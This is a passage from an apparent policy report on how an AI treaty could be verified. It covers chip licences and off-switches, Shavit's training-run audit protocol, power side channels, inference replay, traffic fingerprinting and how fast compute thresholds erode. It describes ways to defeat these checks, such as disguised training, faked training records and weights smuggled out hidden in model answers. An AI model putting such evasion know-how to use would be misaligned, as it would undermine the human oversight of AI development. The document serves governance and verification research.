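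| Requires research and development | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering, licences enforced by hardware, off-switches, programmable guarantees |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it | On-chip limits on links, training runs that need several states' signatures |

The paper's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are also the least mature. Of the six it names as the core of treaty verification, four still require research and development: metering, off-switches, programmable guarantees and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained. Governments could use the other two, physical inspection and control of chipmaking supplies, now or fairly soon. The finding is a serious problem for the Pause Button, which relies heavily on automatic controls, but a smaller one for the MIRI draft, which relies on inspectors at first.

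Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, who wrote the paper, based the ratings on published research and did not survey other experts. Chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private.

CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the controls secure enough. Ansari's paper adds four years for the new chips to become widespread. If firms started now, the controls would be in general use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Chipmaking is concentrated enough for a few governments to insist on such features, but the paper estimates that this concentration could erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one. On these rough dates, the controls might come into general use only a few years before the concentration erodes, or not until afterwards.

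Replacement could be faster when measured in computing power. If the computing power that manufacturers add each quarter keeps doubling every nine months, then four years after production switches to protected chips, older chips will provide only about 2.5% of the total. But they will still be able to train any model they can train today, and a treaty that capped chip production would slow their replacement.

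Firmware licences could help in the meantime. Petrie estimated in 2024 that existing chips with common security features, apparently including the H100, could support his design within a year. The design would be easier to defeat than controls built into the circuits. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper that recommends similar features for export controls, says these features are "not intended to achieve perfect security". Export controls can tolerate some failures, because disabling even some smuggled chips helps. A treaty would need more assurance that a rival could not unlock thousands of chips with a single method.

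### The fear of a foreign off-switch

A country that imports its AI chips has good reason to worry about who can turn them off. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a device. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. In August, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips also had no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them.

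Reber's argument applies to a treaty as well as to export controls. Someone who stole the keys for issuing licences could keep forbidden chips running, and destroying every copy of the keys could eventually stop all the licensed chips too. Petrie proposes reducing these risks by dividing control of the keys among several parties, storing backups in different places and using separate keys for different batches of chips. These measures would make a single theft less damaging, but the licensing system would remain an attractive target.

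China also couldn't rely on Nvidia's assurances, since a chip with 80 billion transistors has many places to hide a flaw. Publishing the design would help, but experts might still miss a weakness its designers included on purpose. Aarne and Petrie note suspicions that America's National Security Agency put such weaknesses in two encryption standards. They suggest that rival countries design the security parts together, justify each choice to one another, and then check that the finished chips match the design.

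Countries that could not cooperate so closely might each supply a security processor for every chip, and the chip would accept a result only if both processors agreed. Neither side could falsify a report alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the duplication might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, which seems affordable. But if a disagreement locks the chip, either side could disable the other's hardware by making its own processor give a wrong answer.

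Shared keys raise a similar problem. If either the United States or China could renew a licence alone, each could keep its own chips running and the licence would restrain neither. If both had to sign, either could shut down the other's data centres by refusing. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely when it could not verify compliance, but either country could veto this to protect its own chips. Requiring three signatures out of five would avoid both problems, provided both countries trusted the other three signatories to act independently.

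States could also limit the damage a refusal would cause. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips without a valid licence might still run approved models, or work in small clusters with slow outside links. A country that lost its licences could keep its AI services but not train large models. These basic permissions would have to be right from the start, because regulators could not reliably force owners to install corrections later.

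A less threatening option is a chip that reports on its work but has no off-switch. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that used such chips would probably be more stable than one with automatic enforcement. If one country cheated, the others could stop complying at once. Under automatic enforcement, a country that had secretly unlocked its own chips could refuse to sign the update that would unlock everyone else's. Chips that only report therefore seem the more realistic starting point for the United States and China, with expiring licences reserved for chips that either government declares lost or stolen.

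## Whether declared computation can be checked without exposing secrets

To verify compliance with a treaty, inspectors from a rival country would have to find out what a data centre has computed, and its operator has good reasons to keep that private. Anyone who copied a frontier model's weights would have the model without paying to train it. The training data and code contain the developer's methods, customers' requests may contain secrets, and an army or intelligence agency may be using some of the chips. Inspectors therefore need to confirm that no prohibited training took place while learning almost nothing else.

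*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides verification into four questions: whether the operator did the work it declared, whether that work followed the rules, whether the same chips did anything else, and whether anyone has undeclared chips. A cheat can choose whichever violation is hardest to detect. Suppose inspectors would catch a false declaration 95% of the time, extra work on declared chips 90% of the time and a hidden cluster 40% of the time. A careful cheat would build the hidden cluster, so the treaty's effective detection rate would be 40%.

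### Shavit's protocol for checking a training run

Much of the later research builds on a protocol by Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a large language model). It uses hashes, which are short strings computed from a file. Any change to the file changes its hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the contents. A developer can therefore commit to a record of its work without showing it to anyone. The protocol works as follows:

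1. At random moments, each chip's firmware pauses the chip and copies the weights in its memory. The operator stores the copy, and the firmware saves its hash where the operator cannot alter it.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run. It contains the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model saved at intervals. Inspectors receive only hashes of this record.
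3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and collect the saved hashes. For each hash, the developer must identify the training run that produced those weights.
4. The developer loads the full record into a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connections. The cluster confirms that the record matches the hashes submitted earlier.
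5. The cluster picks random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. It starts from the earlier one, repeats the training on the recorded data and compares the result with the later one. Small differences are acceptable, because rounding errors make repeated runs drift apart.
6. If the record appears genuine, programs on the cluster check it against the treaty, for instance by adding up the FLOP or searching for banned data. Only the verdict leaves the cluster.

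The snapshots have to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load innocent weights just before each one.

Repeating a whole run would take as much computation as the original, so inspectors would repeat a sample. If inspectors re-run 300 of the segments between checkpoints, and 1% of all segments are false, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. That chance is the same however many segments the run has, but shorter segments take less computation to check. If a developer saved 10,000 checkpoints during a run of 10^26 FLOP, re-running 300 segments would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 86 days on a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s. Saving 100,000 checkpoints would cut this to about nine days. But a checkpoint can take up terabytes, and even at one terabyte each, the developer would have to store 100,000 terabytes until the inspectors came.

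*SciCheck* (2026), a system for verifying scientists' training runs, reduces the storage needed. The scientist uses a single hash to commit to all the checkpoints from one pass through the data, then keeps only the segments drawn for checking. A treaty could do the same if inspectors drew samples regularly during the run.

Inspectors could check a sample of chips rather than every one. In Shavit's example, each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so about 95% of chips would have at least one after a month. If 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips were secretly training a model, inspectors who examined about 240 chips would have a 90% chance of finding a snapshot from that training. Shavit estimated that catching a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world within a month of its end would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, which 232 inspectors could carry out. The International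 Atomic Energy Agency, which checks nuclear material, had about 280 inspectors in 2021. Catching smaller runs would take more inspectors, about 2,300 for the MIRI draft's normal cap of 10^24 FLOP.

### What the protocol assumes

The protocol works only if the chips have secure firmware and tampering leaves visible damage. It also assumes that inspectors know about all the chips and that dangerous models still need large training runs. Many chips sold before 2023 lacked the necessary security features, and Shavit doubted that anyone could add them later.

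AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, which produces no weights to record. The firmware cannot easily recognise such work, so Shavit would exempt some chips at first. The guarantee would then cover only the chips the operator let inspectors monitor, leaving a large gap if the operator is a state.

Fake records are a harder problem. The protocol adapts "proof of learning", a method for showing that a developer trained a particular model, and researchers have found ways to fool the original version. A government might also be willing to use more computation to fake a record than the prohibited run required. Shavit suggests several defences. A treaty could require every run to start from random weights that inspectors can reproduce, so that nobody could report one long run as several short ones. Developers could commit to their data before training starts, which would make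 it hard to tailor a record to fit a later snapshot. Inspectors could also keep some tests secret. But developers cannot commit in advance to the data for post-training that rewards correct answers, because the model generates much of it during the run. Shavit leaves open whether any method can reliably make faking too expensive.

Later work has not solved this problem. *Training Witnesses* (2026) reports that replaying segments from checkpoints still requires a lot of computation from both sides. Statistical methods that need less computation test whether a model was trained on the declared data in roughly the declared order, but often miss undeclared data.

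A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the need for a trusted cluster by showing mathematically that a computation was done correctly without revealing the inputs. Anyone can check such a proof within seconds, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), but producing one takes a lot of computation. One system needs 803 seconds to prove a single step of a model with 13 billion weights, or about 18 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens. *Training Witnesses* cites a faster system for training that takes less than a second per update, but for a model with only 10 million weights, which is 10,000 times smaller than a model with 100 billion.

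### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues would not rely on any single method. They describe six "layers", each of which could in principle answer all four of their questions:

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Keep signed records of the code and data that a chip used | Attackers can probably defeat current versions |
| Network taps | Copy a sample of the data passing between chips or servers and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
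| Power meters and other sensors | Look for activity that the declared work cannot explain | Inspectors also need a trusted cluster to re-run the declared work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Protect and reward staff who report violations | Loyal staff may say nothing |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies between employees' accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

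Adding a layer of verification helps most when it fails for different reasons from the others. A flaw in a chip's design could corrupt both its usage meter and its record of weights, but would not affect a current probe clamped around its power cable. But network taps and power sensors would probably both send their evidence to a trusted cluster, so a state that tampered with the cluster could undermine both.

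Devices outside the chip are also the best way to cover older hardware. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and about 20 million AI chips are now in use. Engineers could add some kinds of taps and sensors to chips already installed. A trusted cluster could still re-run work from these chips, and measurements from the taps and sensors would replace the snapshots as evidence that the chips did only that work.

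Inspectors would then estimate how much computation the chips could have done, based on their number, running time and power use, and subtract the work they had confirmed. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. Over 290 days, 10,000 H100s can complete about 10^26 FLOP. If inspectors confirmed 97% of that, the remaining 3 × 10^24 FLOP would be negligible under a cap of 10^27 but three times the cap in the MIRI draft.

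Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to circumvent the technical layers until much more research is done. The three layers that depend on people are closest to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work. Their RAND Corporation working paper drew on 18 expert interviews and covered only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it provides little evidence about clusters of sixteen chips.

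MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024) reaches a similar judgement about timing. Inspectors could start visiting sites and counting chips immediately. The study rates the feasibility of security cameras as high within two years, and that of recording weights on chips as medium, with one to five years of development. One design for a secure processor beside each chip could be ready to install on existing hardware in under two years. The study considers most of the other methods years away, but argues that governments can often compensate for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. That is reasonable for detection, but more access also puts more of the operator's secrets at risk.

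### Re-running answers to customers

An operator accused of secret training will usually say that its chips were serving customers. Inspectors could test this by rerunning the declared model on a sample of the requests and comparing the new answers with the originals. But a model can answer the same request differently each time. Computers round off after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result, and that order depends partly on how many requests the chips are processing together. In one experiment, a model that always chose the most likely next token still gave 80 different answers when researchers ran the same request 1,000 times.

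If inspectors accept small differences, an operator can exploit them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who smuggles weights out of a data centre by hiding them in ordinary-looking answers. Its detection method, tested on models with 3 to 30 billion weights, adds little to the operator's costs. Companies would have a reason to adopt it even without a treaty, because it would also help them protect their own models.

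*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) reduces the differences between the operator's and the inspector's outputs by having both use the same random numbers to choose each token. More than 98% of tokens then match. When an operator substituted a compressed version of the model, the method detected it almost perfectly within 300 tokens, without any extra work for the operator.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tries to remove the differences completely. Using ordinary processors, he predicted every bit of the results that several kinds of Nvidia chip would produce. The inspector has to know the exact chip model, the software versions, the number format, how the operator split the model between chips and how many requests each step processed together. Of these, only the number of requests changes constantly, and recording it adds almost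 no overhead. The method fails for a few routines in which the chip adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, but these are becoming rare.

Commercial services may be harder to replay. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a longer list of things to record, including the order of requests and the state of temporary memory, and warns that even a complete record does not guarantee an exact match. Cankaya tested only inference. Training adds backward passes and constant exchanges between thousands of chips, so his result does not show that inspectors could replay a training run exactly.

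### Telling training from inference by power use

Training and inference place different demands on a chip, so its power use differs between them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this signal as difficult to use against a state that is trying to hide its work. Three experiments in 2026 give some reason to be more optimistic.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce every second, such as power, temperature and memory use. Over more than 1,400 runs on nine types of chip, their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and without slowing the chips. It flagged about 3% of innocent runs as training. When training was disguised in the ways hardest to detect, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. The operator's software reports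 these readings, so it could falsify them unless the hardware prevented this.

A probe owned by the inspector avoids that weakness. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models new to their program. The signal was especially distinctive when the chip updated the model's weights. Some disguised training was harder to recognise, but the disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so hiding a run in these ways would take longer or need more chips.

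Both programs learned from labelled examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the power signals of permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. This method needs no examples of cheating, so inspectors do not have to anticipate every way of hiding training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short recordings that contained hidden training, and when training alternated with declared inference, it typically raised an alarm after three seconds. But if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make the reference recordings, the system can miss later training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors could catch some of these failures by running known training as a test.

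Kimpson used one chip and a small model, and did not test the detector against an operator who adapted to it. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but at that rate a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could investigate only when hundreds of chips triggered alarms together, as they would during a large training run. This would work if false alarms on different chips were unrelated, but an ordinary software update might cause them across the whole site.

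A power probe can also expose secrets about the AI model being run. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered the design and weights of AI models from physical signals. Their own program worked almost as well with recordings 256 times less detailed, so a slower meter might give inspectors what they need while exposing less.

None of this would help much if training and inference became more alike. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between them may no longer be a useful boundary as developers rely more on post-training and on letting finished models compute for longer.

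### Recording traffic without reading it

A secretly trained model is of limited use unless the model or its outputs can leave the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable between an AI data centre and the outside world. The device hashes all the data that passes through it, and inspectors receive only the hashes while the operator stores the data. Inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility, where computers check that it came from declared work. If 0.1% of records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

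The two countries would not have to trust the same processor. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that they receive only hashes. To keep an operator from hiding signals in the timing and labels of messages, the device also changes both in ways neither side can predict.

Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they estimate that a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months, cheaply enough that lack of money should not delay it. The device would not stop secret training inside the building, and someone could still carry a storage drive out or install a hidden transmitter. Guards and cameras would have to prevent that.

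*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a way to check whether a chip is doing undeclared work. An inspector sends the chip a large random multiplication and times the reply. A weaker or distant chip could not easily reply in time, and a chip busy with undeclared work would presumably reply late.

### Certifying a model's test results

A conditional treaty would need proof that a model had passed its safety tests. The model's owner would not want to hand over the weights, and the testers would not want to reveal their questions because a developer could train the model to pass them.

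*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using a secure area inside a chip that runs only a program both sides have approved. The developer loads the encrypted model, the testers load their encrypted questions, and the program releases the score. The developer must also show that it tested the same model it later deploys, which it could do by comparing hashes of the weights. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted a version of this approach with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. Testing between rival states would be much harder than between a company and a friendly government, and according to the study, current chips are probably not secure enough for rivals.

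Petrie and colleagues describe a simpler fallback for when no program can make the judgement automatically. A representative of the inspectors would examine the records in a closed room and leave with only what they could remember. An AI inspector like the one mentioned earlier might eventually do this job.

### A test that could change a sceptic's mind

A state might well adapt to any of these methods, and most of the experiments used one chip or a few. A convincing test would need at least 1,000 chips running a realistic mixture of customer requests, permitted training and scientific work. A well-paid team that knew how the detectors worked would try to hide prohibited training, changing its methods after each attempt. If inspectors found all of 36 hidden runs, they could be 95% confident that their detection rate was above 92%, roughly the rate needed in the earlier example to deter a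 state that placed a very high value on a secret lead. The test would also need periods with no prohibited training, so that inspectors could count false alarms.

The same test should measure whether secrets leak. The operator could plant a fake customer list and marked model weights, and a second team, acting as a hostile intelligence service, could try to recover them from everything the inspectors took away. Governments that fear espionage would probably care more about this result than about the detection rate.

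Even a mixed result would help negotiators. Suppose the cheating team could regularly hide 1% of the cluster's work but never 10%. If the same shares applied to a site with 100,000 H100s, they would be about 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP over nine months, so inspectors could enforce a cap of 10^26 FLOP there but not one of 10^24.

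## How long a compute threshold stays effective

A cap of 10^26 FLOP may stop being protective within a few years, even if inspectors can enforce it today. *The Closing Window* gives two conditions for a training threshold to work. Training a dangerous model must require a cluster large enough to monitor, and models trained below the threshold must remain harmless. Better algorithms make both conditions harder to meet. Better chips also make each training run cheaper, new methods let developers spread training over distant sites, and a finished model can gain abilities through post-training or by computing for longer before it answers.

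### How fast the compute requirement falls

The standard estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023. They looked only at pre-training, the long first phase of training. Newer estimates are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a yearly factor of 16 to 60 between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

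MIRI grouped models by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, it picked out the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line to estimate how fast the compute needed fell. The median across the scores was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average was 57-fold. But each line was fitted to only a handful of models, and the rates for single scores ranged from about 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold. A reader objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1, which used a lot of compute for their ability, had inflated the result. Without them, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold.

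The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure includes gains from post-training and covers catching up with a capability that a model already has. Catching up can be quick because developers can train a small model on a larger one's answers, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and needed 3% of the compute. The rate at which better algorithms produce new capabilities is harder to measure and may differ. If a dangerous model already exists when a treaty begins, the catch-up rate is the relevant one.

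All the estimates share two weaknesses. Few developers publish their training compute, and newer models may score well because their developers aimed at the benchmarks. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also compares models at their highest reasoning effort, so some of the compute apparently saved in training is instead used at inference. Planning on 3× per year is still risky, because that figure leaves out post-training.

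### From 100,000 chips to 10,000

Suppose that a dangerous run needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today, roughly Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Satellites may miss sites with fewer than about 10,000. If the length of the run stays the same, the time until it fits into a smaller site is:

years = log(chips needed now ÷ chips at the smaller site) ÷ log(yearly gain)

| Yearly gain | Until 10,000 chips are enough | Until 16 chips are enough |
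|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 8 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 4.9 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 3.8 years |
| 16 times | 10 months | 3.2 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 2.1 years |

The table counts in H100-equivalents, so better chips don't change these numbers, but they do lower the cost of each H100-equivalent. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites growth of 1.37 times a year in computing power per dollar. Together with a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, this divides the cost of a run by about 4.1 each year. At that rate, a run that needs $3 billion of chips today would need about $2.6 million of chips in five years, which a medium-sized company could afford.

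If algorithmic efficiency kept improving threefold a year throughout a hardwired ten-year pause, two chips could by the end do work that needed 100,000 at the start. At tenfold a year, one H100 could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two minutes. That is hard to believe, which suggests that we should not extend the faster rates over a decade. A run that needed 100,000 chips at the start would still need at least 10,000 after ten years only if the yearly gain stayed below 1.26 times. A long pause with a fixed threshold therefore works only if the pause itself greatly slows algorithmic progress.

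### How far a pause would slow the gains

There is some reason to expect algorithmic progress to slow greatly under a treaty that limits compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes whose benefit grows with compute: the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Developers who keep enlarging their runs will therefore record efficiency gains every year without inventing anything. If a treaty stopped the growth in compute, those gains would stop too, and a small hidden cluster would benefit less from the methods that work best at scale.

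However, the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates the results to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI considers the argument plausible but not conclusive, and suspects that better training data explains much of the progress. A pause would not necessarily stop data from improving, since companies could keep using existing models to write and filter it.

Research can also continue on little hardware. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers limited to eight H100s could have developed about half of them, and a quarter needed almost no computation. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found that improvements that work at any scale together made small models up to 3.5 times as efficient.

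But *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, also from Epoch AI, reports that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Barnett counts every innovation equally, however much compute it saved, and includes only the experiments in the original publication. By his estimate, the original transformer experiments took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or about a day on one H100. A small team could evidently find the most valuable idea of the period, though others needed much larger runs to learn how valuable it was. A pause would probably delay those larger runs more than the discovery of new ideas, and untested ideas could pile up until the pause ended or someone tried them in secret.

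Compute limits may also constrain innovation more in the future. The amount of hardware used for the innovations in Barnett's list roughly doubled each year. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s.

Nobody has measured how fast algorithms would improve under a treaty. Rahman assumes 50% a year under the MIRI draft, which bans research. At that rate, a run that now needs 100,000 chips would need 10,000 after 5.7 years and about 1,700 after ten. But slow progress also makes longer runs worthwhile, up to two years by Rahman's calculation. A two-year run needs a little over a third as many chips as a nine-month run, so a violator willing to train for two years could get down to 10,000 chips in about 3.2 years instead of 5.7. The violator would also have to keep the run hidden for longer.

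### Training across distant sites

The calculation so far assumes that all the chips are in one place. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two ways of spreading them out: distributed training, which uses several clusters, and decentralised training, in which members of a community contribute their own hardware. Either can make a run harder to detect and shut down.

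In the main technique, DiLoCo, the sites share corrections only occasionally, as in INTELLECT-1, and compress them before sending. The largest published run of this kind by the spring of 2026 trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion weights, using 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about half the MIRI draft's normal cap and a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The sites compressed their corrections 146-fold with almost no loss of quality, and spent 94.5% of their time computing.

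At 2 bytes per weight, the corrections for a model of this size total about 145 GB, which would take more than three hours to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. Compressed 146-fold, they would take about 80 seconds. By comparison, links inside a modern data centre carry 400 gigabits per second or more. Compression on this scale also weakens the case for slow links as a control, because it would cut the 200-second exchange between pods in the earlier example to less than two seconds.

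Spreading a training run across separate clusters is still wasteful. Rahman's simulation suggests that, at 100 megabits per second, a run of 10^25 FLOP would be about a third as efficient as in a single cluster. Efficiency falls steeply towards 10^26 FLOP because the copies of the model drift apart, and averaging many of them loses more and more of the training progress. These estimates are extrapolated from experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion weights. They are worrying for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which published distributed runs have nearly reached, but are much weaker evidence about a cap of 10^27.

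Rahman does not expect internet monitoring to catch a training run spread across multiple sites, because the traffic is encrypted and easy to disguise. Chip registries and rewards for informants look more promising. A distributed run needs more chips than a centralized one and more people to install and maintain them, any of whom might report it. Inspectors who found one site might also find evidence of the others, although newer methods let the run continue at the remaining sites if one is shut down.

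The MIRI draft defines a large cluster only by its computing power. Rahman also recommends monitoring any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in sixteen H100s. This would add roughly 50% to the cost of a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP. Ordinary research workstations have less memory than that, so the change would affect few legitimate users.

### Capability that a training limit misses

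Post-training can add a lot of capability for comparatively little compute, and most of the efficiency estimates hardly capture these gains. Epoch AI finds too little public data to estimate a trend. A cap on pre-training compute alone would miss the gains from post-training.

Another problem is that training limits do not count the extra computing a model does during inference, before it answers. *The Closing Window* points out that if dangerous results took a great deal of inference, only large clusters could produce them, and inspectors would already be watching those. But a frontier model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train may run on a few, so monitoring large clusters will not contain a model that is dangerous in ordinary use.

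### Four remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it helps with | Cost to permitted development |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold | Better algorithms | Prohibits more harmless models each year |
| Restrict research | The rate of improvement itself | Slows useful work that relies on the same methods |
| Count post-training and inference | Capability added later | More records, and less room to improve or run legal models |
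| Test capabilities | Any declared model, however it was trained | Delays and testing costs, but harmless models can go ahead |

Lowering the threshold is the simplest remedy, but its drawbacks soon become serious. To keep covering the same capability, a cap of 10^27 FLOP would have to fall to 10^25 in 4.2 years if training became three times as efficient each year, or in two years if it became ten times as efficient each year. Kumar and Manning expect at least 103 models to exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and the lower cap would prohibit new models of that size whether or not they were dangerous. It would also do little once a prohibited run could fit into a site that inspectors could not find.

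Existing law gives little guidance on how to revise a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and allows officials to change that figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the Act has no formula for doing so. Some researchers have recommended raising the figure to 10^26, which makes sense if the aim is to regulate only the largest current models. A treaty meant to keep a particular capability out of reach has to lower its threshold over time, and its parties would do well to agree on a schedule before their companies have models that a lower threshold would prohibit.

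Restricting research is the only remedy that slows the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. *The Closing Window* considers some restriction necessary for any halt lasting more than a few months, but Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much time a ban would gain. This gap matters because a ban would be the most intrusive part of a treaty and the one with the least certain benefit.

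Counting post-training compute is reasonable under any cap, since the developer already has the records. Counting inference compute would harm ordinary users much more, because a popular chatbot could reach the limit, as it could under Aguirre's speed cap. Limiting the compute spent on a single task would harm them less, but inspectors would have to see more of what customers do to know which requests belong together.

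Capability tests could make up for a threshold that was slightly wrong, but a model must exist before it can fail a test, and *The Closing Window* calls proving that a developer has deleted every copy an unsolved problem. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Testers also cannot examine a model that its owner hides. Tests would be more useful as a warning. If testers examined models trained well below the cap each year and found one close to a dangerous level, the parties could lower the cap before other developers reached that level. This would leave harmless work unrestricted for longer than lowering the cap on a fixed schedule, but it requires tests that people trust and a cap that officials can change within months.

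### Measuring how much time a treaty buys

The most useful number would be the yearly gain in compute efficiency for the capabilities a treaty is meant to prevent, such as automating AI research, rather than for general benchmarks. Measuring it would require developers to tell inspectors how much compute they used in all of training, including post-training and the models that wrote their data. MIRI predicted in its post that by 29 September 2026 someone would match the score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released a year earlier, with about a twentieth of the training compute. Researchers can check this prediction, but for a fair comparison they have to score both models on the same version of the benchmark index.

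Larger experiments could show how much of the gain depends on scale. Researchers could train models with the methods of 2018, 2022 and 2026 at several sizes up to 10^22 FLOP, 10,000 times the compute of the existing experiments. Each of the largest runs would take about seven hours on 1,000 H100s. If the newer methods' advantage shrank sharply in the smaller runs, hidden clusters would be less of a threat than the table suggests.

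A government could also measure the effect of a pause by giving some research teams eight H100s each and others 1,000, letting them work for a year, and then testing their best methods in a large run. If the teams with eight chips made nearly as much progress as those with 1,000, a limit on chips alone would delay AI development only briefly.

Inspectors would also need to know the smallest site they can reliably find and the largest run that developers have spread across several sites. If the yearly gain is threefold, finding sites half as large would keep the threshold effective for about seven and a half months longer. Slowing the gain from three times to two would add almost 15 months, and slowing it to 1.5 times would add more than three and a half years if violators did not lengthen their runs.

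## What arms control verification achieved and where the comparison fails

For more than fifty years, arms control inspectors have counted dangerous materials that also have peaceful uses, watched factory gates and looked for secret sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examined the nuclear part of this record and found that the strongest verification system for each kind of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, but that weaker earlier systems missed serious violations.

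### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five states with nuclear weapons and commits its other members never to acquire them. Those members must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and let it check the declaration. These checks, known as safeguards, concentrate on uranium and plutonium because obtaining enough of either in usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb. Treaties that track AI chips are based on the same reasoning.

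A plant's operator measures all the material that enters or leaves an area and periodically takes stock of what is there. The accounts then give:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the operator, the national authority and the agency each test whether measurement error could explain a discrepancy in the accounts. Inspectors can mostly count material that stays in separate items, such as fuel rods, but powders and liquids are harder to account for. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, 80 kg could disappear without the accounts clearly showing a loss.

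The IAEA judges such gaps by the "significant quantity", roughly the amount a state needs for one bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, so the missing 80 kg of plutonium would be enough for ten bombs. Some critics think a bomb might need only an eighth to a half as much.

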